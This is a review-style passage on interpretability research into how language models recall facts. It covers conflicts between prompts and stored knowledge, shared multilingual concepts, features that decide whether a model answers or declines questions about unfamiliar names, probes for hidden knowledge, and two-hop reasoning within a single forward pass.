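A false statement in the prompt adds a competing contribution. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for Poland's capital. They used 62,992 such prompts, pairing 248 countries with false capitals, and counted how often the models answered with the stored fact ("Warsaw") or the city in the prompt ("London").

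The more often a country appeared in the Pile, the training data of the Pythia models, the more often those models gave its real capital. They gave the false city more often when it was rarely mentioned, like Palikir, than when it was common, like Beijing. Larger models gave the real capital more often, first for frequently mentioned countries and then, as size increased, for rarer ones too.

The researchers used direct logit attribution to find a "memory head" in layer 15 of Pythia 1.4B that favoured the real capital and an "in-context head" in layer 19 that favoured the false one. Multiplying the memory head's values by −0.7 raised the share of answers giving the false capital to 88% and left only 4% giving the real one.

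This shows that a single head can control the answer, but not that the answer normally depends on that head alone. A negative multiplier reverses the head's output, so a head that raised "Warsaw" now lowers it. Getting the model to ignore the false statement was harder, and the effects of these heads didn't necessarily carry over to other tasks.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts on a broader range of topics, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They kept 10,000 facts that GPT-2 small completed correctly without the false statement. When the prompt included it, the model gave the false answer 96% of the time.

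In the early layers, the logit lens showed the true answer, "Apple", mainly at the "iPhone" token and the false answer, "Google", most strongly at the "Google" token. Attention outputs then contributed more than MLPs to the lead of "Google" over "Apple" at the final position. Two attention heads in layers 10 and 11 accounted for about 70% of all contributions in favour of "Apple".

These two heads attended mainly to "Google", not to "iPhone", and lowered the logit for "Google". If the logits are 15 for "Google" and 14 for "Apple", a head that subtracts 2 from "Google" makes "Apple" win without raising the logit for "Apple". Ortu and colleagues note that earlier work had already identified both as heads that suppress copying. It would therefore be misleading to say that they store or retrieve the fact.

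Removing both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to "Google" by 5 instead raised the share to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. The researchers tried four multipliers, and 5 was the most effective.

### Memory and context in newer models

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026) repeated the experiment with false capitals on 31 models, including Qwen3 and Ministral 3, and added five other relations. It confirmed that larger models rely more on stored facts. The correlation between model size and how often a model gave the stored answer was 0.53 over all relations, though model families differed a lot.

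Some of this correlation comes from differences in what the models can recall. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name any of the book authors in the test even without a false statement, so they had no stored answer that could override one. This is less of a problem for capitals, where models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more.

The frequency effect appeared clearly in 17 of the 31 models but was absent from Qwen3 14B and 32B. Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so they may have learned even rare capitals well enough that frequency no longer mattered. The researchers may also have missed an effect because Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's training data, so they had to use word frequencies from other texts.

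The wording of the prompt changed the results more than anything else:

- Beginning the final sentence with "Of course" instead of using a question-and-answer format changed the rate of stored answers by as much as 95 percentage points in Qwen3 14B. (The abstract gives a maximum of 80 points.)
- A coherent passage that elaborated on the false claim raised the probability of the false answer in all 31 models.
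- Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells raised the share of false answers in Pythia 2.8B from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, unrelated text had the opposite effect.

Further training of the base model had no consistent effect either. For capitals, it made the Qwen3 models 10 points less likely to give the stored answer, but the Instruct versions of Ministral 3 were 41 points more likely to do so.

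*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports an even weaker role for memory. When the prompt contained a single source that contradicted the stored fact, four of the five models followed the source 97–100% of the time when they were unsure of the fact and 94–99% of the time when they were certain. According to *Task Matters* (2025), conflicts between the prompt and memory do little harm in tasks that require little stored knowledge but considerably reduce performance in tasks that require a lot.

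Research on individual heads also complicates the 2023 account. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) finds that the influence of particular heads varies by subject, and varies more in larger models. Fouilhé and colleagues cite experiments by Li and colleagues (2025) in which "memory heads" and "context heads" switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. These labels therefore seem to describe what a head does for one kind of prompt rather than a fixed function.

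There is still good evidence that stored and supplied answers compete at the final position, mostly in the upper half of the layers. Fouilhé and colleagues saw the two answers separate there in every model family they tested. But there doesn't seem to be a general rule for which answer wins, and a result from one prompt format is weak evidence about another.

### Shared concepts and the language of the answer

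A model that can answer in several languages also has to choose which one to use. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses attribution graphs to study this choice in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The task, which is simpler than factual recall, was to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for "small" and for antonyms led to features for "large". Other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped to select "large", "grand" or "大".

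Each part could be changed separately:

| Features replaced | Result |
|---|---|
| Antonym features, with synonym features | A word similar to "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Features for "small", with features for "hot" | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Features for the prompt's language, with those for another | The opposite of "small", in the other language |

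The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is good evidence that the model uses the same concepts for all three languages. However, the synonym features needed six times their normal strength, so the intervention put the model in an unusual state.

As in the Colosseum example, one set of features favours a meaning and another favours words of a particular type. Addition is again only part of the explanation, because the antonym features seemed to work partly by changing where attention heads attend.

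In a broader test with translated paragraphs, the active features in different languages overlapped most in the middle layers. The first and last layers were much more specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. English still had a special role, because the shared features often had stronger direct connections to English words.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found a similar pattern in 2026 with the Jacobian lens. A Claude model received a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "小" (small) and answered "大" (big). In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as "大". The lens also showed the word "Chinese". When the researchers swapped the representations of "big" and "bigger" for those of "long" and "longer", the answer changed to "长" (long).

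The model clearly used the representation labelled "big" to produce a Chinese word, but it is harder to say whether that representation is English. The lens labels a direction with the tokens that the direction tends to make more likely, so a language-neutral concept of size could have an English label because it has stronger connections to English output.

### Facts that a model recalls in only some languages

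A model may answer a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another, even if the languages share concepts inside the model. *Paths Not Taken* proposes that models first retrieve the answer through mechanisms centred on English and then translate it in later layers. The paper finds that models sometimes fail to retrieve the right English answer, and sometimes retrieve it but still give a wrong answer in the language of the question.

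*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) attributes wrong and inconsistent answers across languages mainly to the late change from shared concepts to the target language. In its test of this explanation, a shortcut that bypasses the computations in the final layers made answers more accurate and more consistent between languages. In such cases, the fact is already available in the middle layers, but the model loses it before the output. *PolyFact* (2026) cites several studies that found problems at this late stage and also at the beginning, where the model fails to translate the prompt into shared representations.

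Other failures look more like missing knowledge. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) gives the example of a model that could say in Arabic, but not in English or Swahili, that Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia. Late translation from English can't explain this, because the model failed in English too. The paper concludes that models often memorize facts separately for each language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tracked recall during training and found that how often a fact appears in the training data largely explains whether the model recalls it correctly.

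These findings are compatible if the languages share most of the later steps but not the recognition of names. "Rashed Al Shashai" in Latin letters and the same name in Arabic script consist of different tokens, so the early layers have to learn each spelling separately. If most texts about him are in Arabic, the model may retrieve the right facts only for the Arabic spelling. Researchers could test this by patching the vector from the end of the Arabic name into the English prompt. If the model then answered "Saudi Arabia" in English, it would be failing only to recognize the name in Latin letters, and the rest of the recall process would be intact.

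## How does the model settle whether it knows the answer?

The model always ranks some word first in its output, even when a question is about someone who doesn't exist. For it to reply that it doesn't know, something must make that reply rank higher than its best guess at an answer.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey and colleagues looked for the source of such replies in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without chat formatting, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess for a model trained to continue text, because such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. When a user asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him. It answered "Basketball" when asked the same question about Michael Jordan.

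The attribution graphs for the two chat prompts suggest the following mechanism:

1. Features that respond to chat prompts in general activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the push towards refusal is on by default.
2. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" activate features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. Sports features raise the names of sports, but not enough to win.
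3. "Michael Jordan" activates features specific to him. These activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features and let "Basketball" win.

A second pair of names shows how this mechanism can fail. The researchers asked the model for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, and it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. They then asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write.

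Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. Apparently, recognizing the name was enough to suppress the refusal, and the model then produced a plausible paper title for someone who works on deep learning. On this account, the model makes a confident error when it recognizes the name but lacks the requested fact.

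The researchers tested the mechanism by changing the features directly:

| Question about | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Activate "known" features | A seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Michael Jordan | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | Activate "unknown name" features | No refusal |
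| Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" features | An invented answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known" features | A refusal |

Four of the five results fit the account. The exception is the third, possibly because the inhibition from Jordan's "known" features was too strong for the "unknown name" features to overcome. Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The explanation of confident errors rests on a single natural example.

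### Known and unknown entities in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had earlier found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the 2B and 9B versions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the cases in between.

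They then analysed the vector at the end of each name with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into a small number of active features. For each feature, they calculated:

**separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it**

A feature that responds to 80% of the known names and 5% of the unknown ones would score 0.75, the difference between the two rates. Reversing the subtraction finds features that respond mainly to unknown names. In the 2B model, which has 26 layers, both scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

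Some features distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types. The best "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while the best "known" feature responded to the real names. The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles, and the "known" features less often.

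To see whether the features affect refusals, the researchers asked the chat version of the 2B model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature at the end of the name and at the formatting tokens after the question made the model refuse nearly every time. Adding the "known" feature made it refuse slightly less often. In one example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer when the researchers added the "known" feature. In another, adding the "unknown" feature made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player.

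These additions were about twice as large as the vectors they modified, so they may have pushed the model into an abnormal state. A different test supports the same conclusion without adding any vectors. The researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals became much rarer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers had found these features in the base model, which had not been trained on when to refuse. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing recognition signal to a new response. This fits the Batkin example, where Claude guessed a sport without chat formatting but apologized when the formatting was present.

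The features also affect recall. Two attention heads in layers 18 and 20 of the 2B model, which extract facts from the name, attended more to known names than to unknown ones. When the researchers added the "unknown" feature to a known name, these heads attended to it less. The "known" feature had the opposite effect. An unfamiliar name may therefore make a refusal more likely and also reduce how much the model retrieves.

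### Signals about a particular answer

Recognizing Karpathy's name was a poor guide to whether Claude could name one of his papers, so researchers have also looked for signals that depend on the question or the answer as well as the name.

Ferrando and colleagues looked at questions that an earlier 2B Gemma chat model answered instead of refusing. Just before the answer, one feature was more active when the answer was going to be wrong. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73. AUC here is the probability that the feature is more active before a randomly chosen wrong answer than before a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would give 0.5. The same feature responds to ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

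Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict errors and compared different token positions. On TriviaQA, their results for two chat models were:

| Where the probe read the vector | AUC, Mistral 7B | AUC, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Last token of the whole reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" | 0.85 | 0.83 |

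The first row shows that the vector carries some information about whether the model will answer correctly before it has written anything. *On the Tip of the Tongue*, by Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), supports this without using a probe. In all 16 open models they tested, a more even spread of probabilities for the first answer token predicted an error, with an AUC of roughly 0.6–0.85.

Probes may add less than the comparison between positions suggests, because in Llama the lowest logit among the answer's tokens reached an AUC of 0.79, not far below the best probe's 0.83. Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one task worked on others only if they required similar skills. For example, a probe trained on factual questions was no better than the output probabilities at finding errors in sentiment analysis. Models are therefore unlikely to have one general signal for truth.

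Predicting an error also doesn't require knowing the right answer, just as someone can be sure that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia without knowing that Canberra is. Orgad and colleagues went further and used their probes to compare different answers to the same question. Sometimes the probe gave the correct answer the highest score even though the model usually gave a wrong one.

### Can a model know an answer that it doesn't give?

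Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition. For a given question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate how often a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher:

**K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs**

A fact counts as fully known if K = 1. An external score can use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its internal vectors. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score gives a significantly higher average K than any external score.

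The researchers tested chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they collected the model's most probable answer and 1,000 random samples, then added the correct answer if it was missing. The external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model judges the answer correct when asked. For the internal score, they trained a linear probe on the vector the model produces after reading the question followed by a candidate answer.

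One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores were:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
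| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, while the model generated "BMW" about three quarters of the time. The probe's scores were all below 0.5, so it would have rejected every candidate if used as a simple classifier, but K measures only the order of the scores.

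The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four types of question. Its average lead over the best external score was 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma. Llama's gap was small mainly because it did fairly well when asked to judge candidate answers. Much of what it failed to generate was therefore accessible through a different prompt.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 samples. The researchers then counted only questions where the model had produced no correct answer in any wording and had less than a 1% probability of generating the reference answer, and 7.2% of the questions still qualified.

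Hidden knowledge of this kind is hard to use. Choosing whichever of the 1,000 sampled answers the probe scored highest raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but ensuring that would require knowing the answer already.

### Does the probe supply the knowledge itself?

If the *Inside-Out* probe had learned from its training examples who wrote a particular book, a high score would reveal nothing about the model. Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions against this:

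- They removed the test questions from the training data. For marriages, they also removed people who appeared as a spouse in the test set, because "A is married to B" gives away the answer about B.
- They kept the probe simple. A linear classifier trained on 2,000 questions has no way to store the spouses of people it has never seen, and 1,000 questions gave nearly the same performance.
- They trained it mostly on questions that the model could answer, with one correct and one wrong answer to each. A probe trained on known and unknown questions together might learn to recognize easy questions instead of correct answers.
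- They compared candidates only within the same question, so recognizing an easy question wouldn't raise K.

These precautions make it very unlikely that the probe memorized the test answers, but it could still rely on a general clue unrelated to the fact. In the Volvo example, both correct answers share a word with the question and none of the wrong ones do, so a probe that only detected repeated words would also get a perfect score. The probe might also give higher scores to well-known or well-formed names. Researchers could test this by scoring the same candidates after a different question of the same type. If the ranking stayed the same, it would depend only on the names.

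The probe is less likely to rely on an answer's probability. It could have learned to do so, because in its training data the correct answer was the model's top choice and the wrong one was sampled at a high temperature. But a probe that preferred probable answers would have given one of its lowest scores to an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

The comparison between internal and external scores isn't entirely fair, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the external scores weren't trained at all. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the researchers tried only three. A better prompt for judging candidates might narrow the gap.

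The probe reads a vector that the model computes *after* receiving the candidate. A high score for "Volvo Buses" therefore suggests that the model can recognize the answer, but it doesn't show that the answer was already present in the model's vectors when it generated "BMW".

### Missing facts or failed recall

Other researchers have tried to separate missing facts from failed recall without using a probe. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They used two behavioural definitions:

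- A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the missing name after reading the original article up to that point. It may complete the sentence or answer a direct question about it, and only one of these has to work.
- A model *knows* a fact if it can answer four separate questions about it without the article. Two ask where Oasis first played, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

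A model passed a question if it answered correctly in more than half of its eight attempts, not counting answers that the grader couldn't classify as right or wrong. The encoding test didn't allow written reasoning, to keep the model from working out the fact from other facts.

OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Such models still failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when they didn't write out their reasoning. In the open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the 1B version to 23% in the 27B version, but failed recall became more common. Larger models seem to store more facts without necessarily getting better at recalling them.

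Recall depended heavily on how well known a fact was. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-visited pages, but 63.3% of those from the least-visited. Recall also depended on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the article's direction and 74% when it was reversed. On multiple-choice questions, however, reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. The reversal curse may therefore be partly a failure to retrieve facts that the model can recognize.

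The two definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. If a model passed each of the four questions for 93% of the facts, and its results on the questions were independent, it would pass all four for only 75%. But GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of encoded facts on the direct questions alone, so the strict definition can't explain the whole gap.

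The article text, about 116 words on average, may also help a model guess. The researchers selected facts they considered hard to guess, but they used another language model to select them. The facts come from Wikipedia, which is probably in every model's training data, so the encoding rates may be much lower for facts from obscure sources.

Sok and colleagues used a much smaller hint, starting the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and letting it continue. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. Random first tokens made every model less accurate. In Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, but a generic opening phrase had no effect.

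A correct first token reveals part of the answer, so a model could use it to guess something it never learned. The results in other languages suggest that the amount of information in the token matters. Qwen 2.5 72B gained 18.3 percentage points in English but only 3.7 in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter.

Two further results support failed recall as an explanation for many of these errors. The models solved most of the corrected questions in at least some attempts with written reasoning. They also continued a correct first token more confidently than a wrong one that was equally probable and led to the same type of answer. The second result is stronger evidence against the guessing objection, because both tokens narrow down the answer but only the correct one fits the fact.

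### Why written reasoning helps with simple facts

Written reasoning can help a model answer a question that has no intermediate steps to work out, such as where Oasis first played. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained for such reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models encoded but couldn't recall directly. For facts that the models didn't encode, the rate was at most 20%. If reasoning mainly improved guesses, we would expect the two rates to be closer.

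Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated the cause using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and checked whether any was correct. Reasoning helped all three models on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Questions labelled as complex didn't benefit more than simple ones, although the test included only about 100 complex questions.

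Part of the effect doesn't depend on the reasoning's content. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning was replaced with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain didn't come only from switching the model into reasoning mode. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results worse.

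Filler gives the model more token positions at which to process the question. Real reasoning also lets the model write down intermediate results, and it worked better than filler of any length.

The content of the reasoning seems to help mainly by bringing up related facts. The researchers extracted these facts from Gemini's reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. The related facts may work much like the article text in Calderon and colleagues' encoding test, except that the model generates them itself.

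It can also generate false ones, so a plausible series of recalled facts doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues checked the intermediate facts with a search-enabled model and found that reasoning with invented facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. This may be partly because models invent more when they know less about a topic.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning by default when recalling facts. It tested four models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, which they don't need for mathematics or coding. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, improved their access to stored facts.

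*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also improve direct answers without adding new facts. The training strengthens correct answers that the model already produces occasionally, until the model gives them reliably. Because the correct answer must appear in at least some samples, this method would probably do little for the 7.2% of questions in *Inside-Out* where the probe ranked the right answer first but the model never generated it.

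## What happens when a short question needs two facts?

The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" looks much like the one about France, but it doesn't name the state. Completing it takes two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The first fact determines which state's capital to look up. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Texas is the bridge entity, the unstated item that connects the two facts.

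If a model doesn't write out its reasoning, it has to do both lookups in one forward pass and in the right order. If it doesn't identify the state as Texas until layer 12 but can only look up capitals in layers 4–8, it is too late to look up the capital in that pass.

The model could also answer "Austin" without using the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Dallas and Austin appear together in so many texts that the model may have learned a direct link between them, known as a shortcut. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model combined two facts. To find out whether it did, researchers have to look inside the model or ask questions that no shortcut could answer.

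### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues made an attribution graph for this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answers "Austin". The main route has three parts:

1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas".
2. Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which favour capitals in general.
3. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features, which make "Austin" the most probable next word.

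The model also uses a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that skips the intermediate step of Texas. Both routes operate in the same forward pass and support the same answer.

When the researchers suppressed the "capital" features in Claude itself, the "say a capital" features weakened but "Texas" stayed largely unchanged, so the model seems to work out the state and the type of answer separately. Suppressing "Dallas" led the model to name the capitals of other states, and suppressing "say a capital" led it to give words that weren't capitals.

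In the most informative test, the researchers first ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a model that relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin would still have answered "Austin".

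This shows that the model can use the state to find the capital, but not how much the shortcut normally contributes. The researchers chose how strongly to activate "California", and a strong enough intervention could outweigh a shortcut that matters in an ordinary run. Some replacements that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly than California, which Lindsey and colleagues suggest is because these features fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt.

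### Swapping a spider for an ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* extends this test to newer models and more questions. In one example, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the Jacobian lens detects it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction at every token position, the answer changed to "6".

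A memorized link between webs and the number 8 can't explain this result, because the prompt still described an animal that spins webs. The model must have used its representation of the animal to look up the number of legs.

The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, replacing the bridge entity in each with a random alternative from the same category. The answer that fits the alternative became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high for a test that requires one specific new answer.

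The difference between the models is less certain. If each question counts once, Haiku had 27 successes and the larger models had 35, a difference that could be due to chance. Sonnet's 70% success rate also doesn't mean that it answers 70% of such questions in two steps. A swap can fail because the model used a shortcut or because the lens direction poorly matches the model's own representation of the bridge entity.

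A swap could also succeed without any lookup. If the "ant" direction happened to contain a little of the "6" direction, the swap would raise the score of "6" directly. To test for this, the researchers swapped either the bridge entities or the answers in Sonnet 4.5, at different ranges of layers. If the bridge swap worked only because it contained a trace of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials, the bridge swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier.

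We would expect this if the model worked in two steps. Once the model has looked up the number of legs, changing the animal should no longer matter, but changing the number still should. The median can't rule out traces of the answer in individual cases, but these are unlikely to explain the overall result.

### Which part of the vector carries the bridge entity?

The same paper divides each internal vector into two parts. The first, its *J-space* component, is the closest match that a small number of J-lens vectors can produce when added together with positive weights. The J-space holds concepts that the model is ready to put into words. The second part is the remainder, which is usually much larger.

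The swaps of J-lens vectors show that the J-space can carry a bridge entity. To find out whether the remainder can do the same job, the researchers needed a representation that didn't come from the lens:

1. For a bridge entity such as China, they collected prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different questions about it.
2. They averaged the model's vectors over these prompts and subtracted the average over all bridge entities. The result is a direction for "China".
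3. They split this direction into its J-space component, which typically explained 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder.
4. They swapped one bridge entity for another using only one of the two parts, on a new set of 90 two-hop questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to fit the new bridge entity |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors, as in the spider example | 60% |
| J-space component of the averaged direction | 61% |
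| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space component held at its normal values | 6% |

The small J-space component was as effective as the J-lens vectors. The remainder had some effect, but the last row suggests it acted mostly through the J-space. Later layers could apparently use the altered remainder to write the new entity into the J-space, and holding the J-space fixed prevented this.

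The lens selects the "ant" direction because it makes the model more likely to say "ant". That doesn't guarantee that the direction will make the model say "6", as this test requires. This is a response to the objection that we should expect the lens's directions to have a larger effect than others because they are selected for their influence on the output.

The 6% result is harder to interpret because holding the J-space at its normal values keeps the old bridge entity there. The later layers therefore receive "China" from one part of the vector and "France" from the other. The result shows that the J-space has the stronger effect when the two parts conflict, but the remainder may still contribute when they agree.

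### Do the steps happen in order?

If each step depends on the one before, the intermediate results should appear in order from earlier to later layers. They did in an arithmetic example from the same paper. Claude Opus 4.5 received "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. The three numbers reached the top of the lens's ranking in that order, and activation patching confirmed that the model used them at roughly the depths where they appeared.

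The facts needed to answer a question seem to follow a less tidy sequence. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answer questions that need two, three or four facts. They read the models' internal vectors with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a separate prompt and has the model describe what the vector stands for. For each question the model answered correctly, they recorded the earliest layer at which each entity became readable.

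When a question needed two facts, Llama's layers followed the expected order on average. The bridge entity became readable at layer 4.6, at the end of the subject's name, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. With four facts, the order reversed, and the answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this *layer-order inversion*. It was also common in individual questions with fewer facts. The answer came before the first bridge entity in 37% of questions with two facts, 46% with three and 70% with four.

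There are reasons to be careful with these numbers:

- Early vectors often produce near-random text in Patchscopes, and that text tends to mention common countries and cities, which may match the answer by chance. When the researchers kept only the outputs most similar to the questions, the order in Llama stayed reversed for four facts, but with one of the two filters the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2.
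- In GPT-J, the averages for four facts were not reversed. The first bridge entity became readable at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5.
- An answer can be readable before the model uses it.

Liu and colleagues addressed the last problem by corrupting individual vectors during an otherwise normal run. In GPT-J, corrupting early-layer vectors at the end of the question reduced the answer's probability more than corrupting those at the subject. Corrupting the end-of-question vectors had a much weaker effect in Llama, the stronger model.

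The researchers hypothesize that the early layers recall several likely answers from the context and that attention in later layers selects among them. For "the capital of the state containing", the model could favour well-known state capitals before it has identified the state.

This account is compatible with the swap experiments. An early guess and a step-by-step lookup can both raise the score of "Austin", as a shortcut and the main route do in the Dallas graph. The swaps show that the bridge entity can determine the answer, but the model may still have had candidate answers before it identified that entity.

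### Failures with two known facts

A model can answer two questions correctly and still give a wrong answer to the two-hop question that combines them. Press and colleagues introduced the *compositionality gap* in 2023 to measure how often this happens.

Liu and colleagues sorted their questions in a way that lets us calculate the opposite, the share that each model got right when it knew every fact involved:

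| Facts needed | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 44% | 59% |
| Three | 27% | 41% |
| Four | 19% | 41% |

So even when a question needed only two facts, Llama failed on about four in ten of the questions for which it had all the necessary knowledge. The swap experiments are consistent with this, because they show how a model can find an answer and don't measure how often it succeeds.

Earlier studies tried to find which of the two steps models perform less reliably. In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues found substantial evidence that models perform the first step, but only moderate evidence that they perform the second. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second. Results also varied a lot between types of question.

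Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found that a model often identifies the bridge entity correctly but then doesn't use it. One possible explanation is that the model identifies the entity too late, after the layers that could look up the next fact. They tested this with back-patching, which copies a vector from a higher layer into a lower one and reruns the layers in between. Performance on two-hop questions improved, as we would expect if this explanation were right. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the copied vector strengthens the early recall of the answer itself. We can't tell from the improvement alone which explanation is right.

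Some correct answers come from shortcuts. According to a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, memorized answers can explain much, but not all, of the success on real-world two-hop questions. Yao and colleagues had already found that models can answer some of these questions even after the first fact has been removed from the model. Filtering out questions whose subject and answer appear together in the training text would help, but this is hard to do reliably across trillions of tokens.

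### Invented facts

Researchers can rule out shortcuts by teaching a model facts that no earlier text contains. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 sets of facts about fictional people. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned (trained further) Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these facts.

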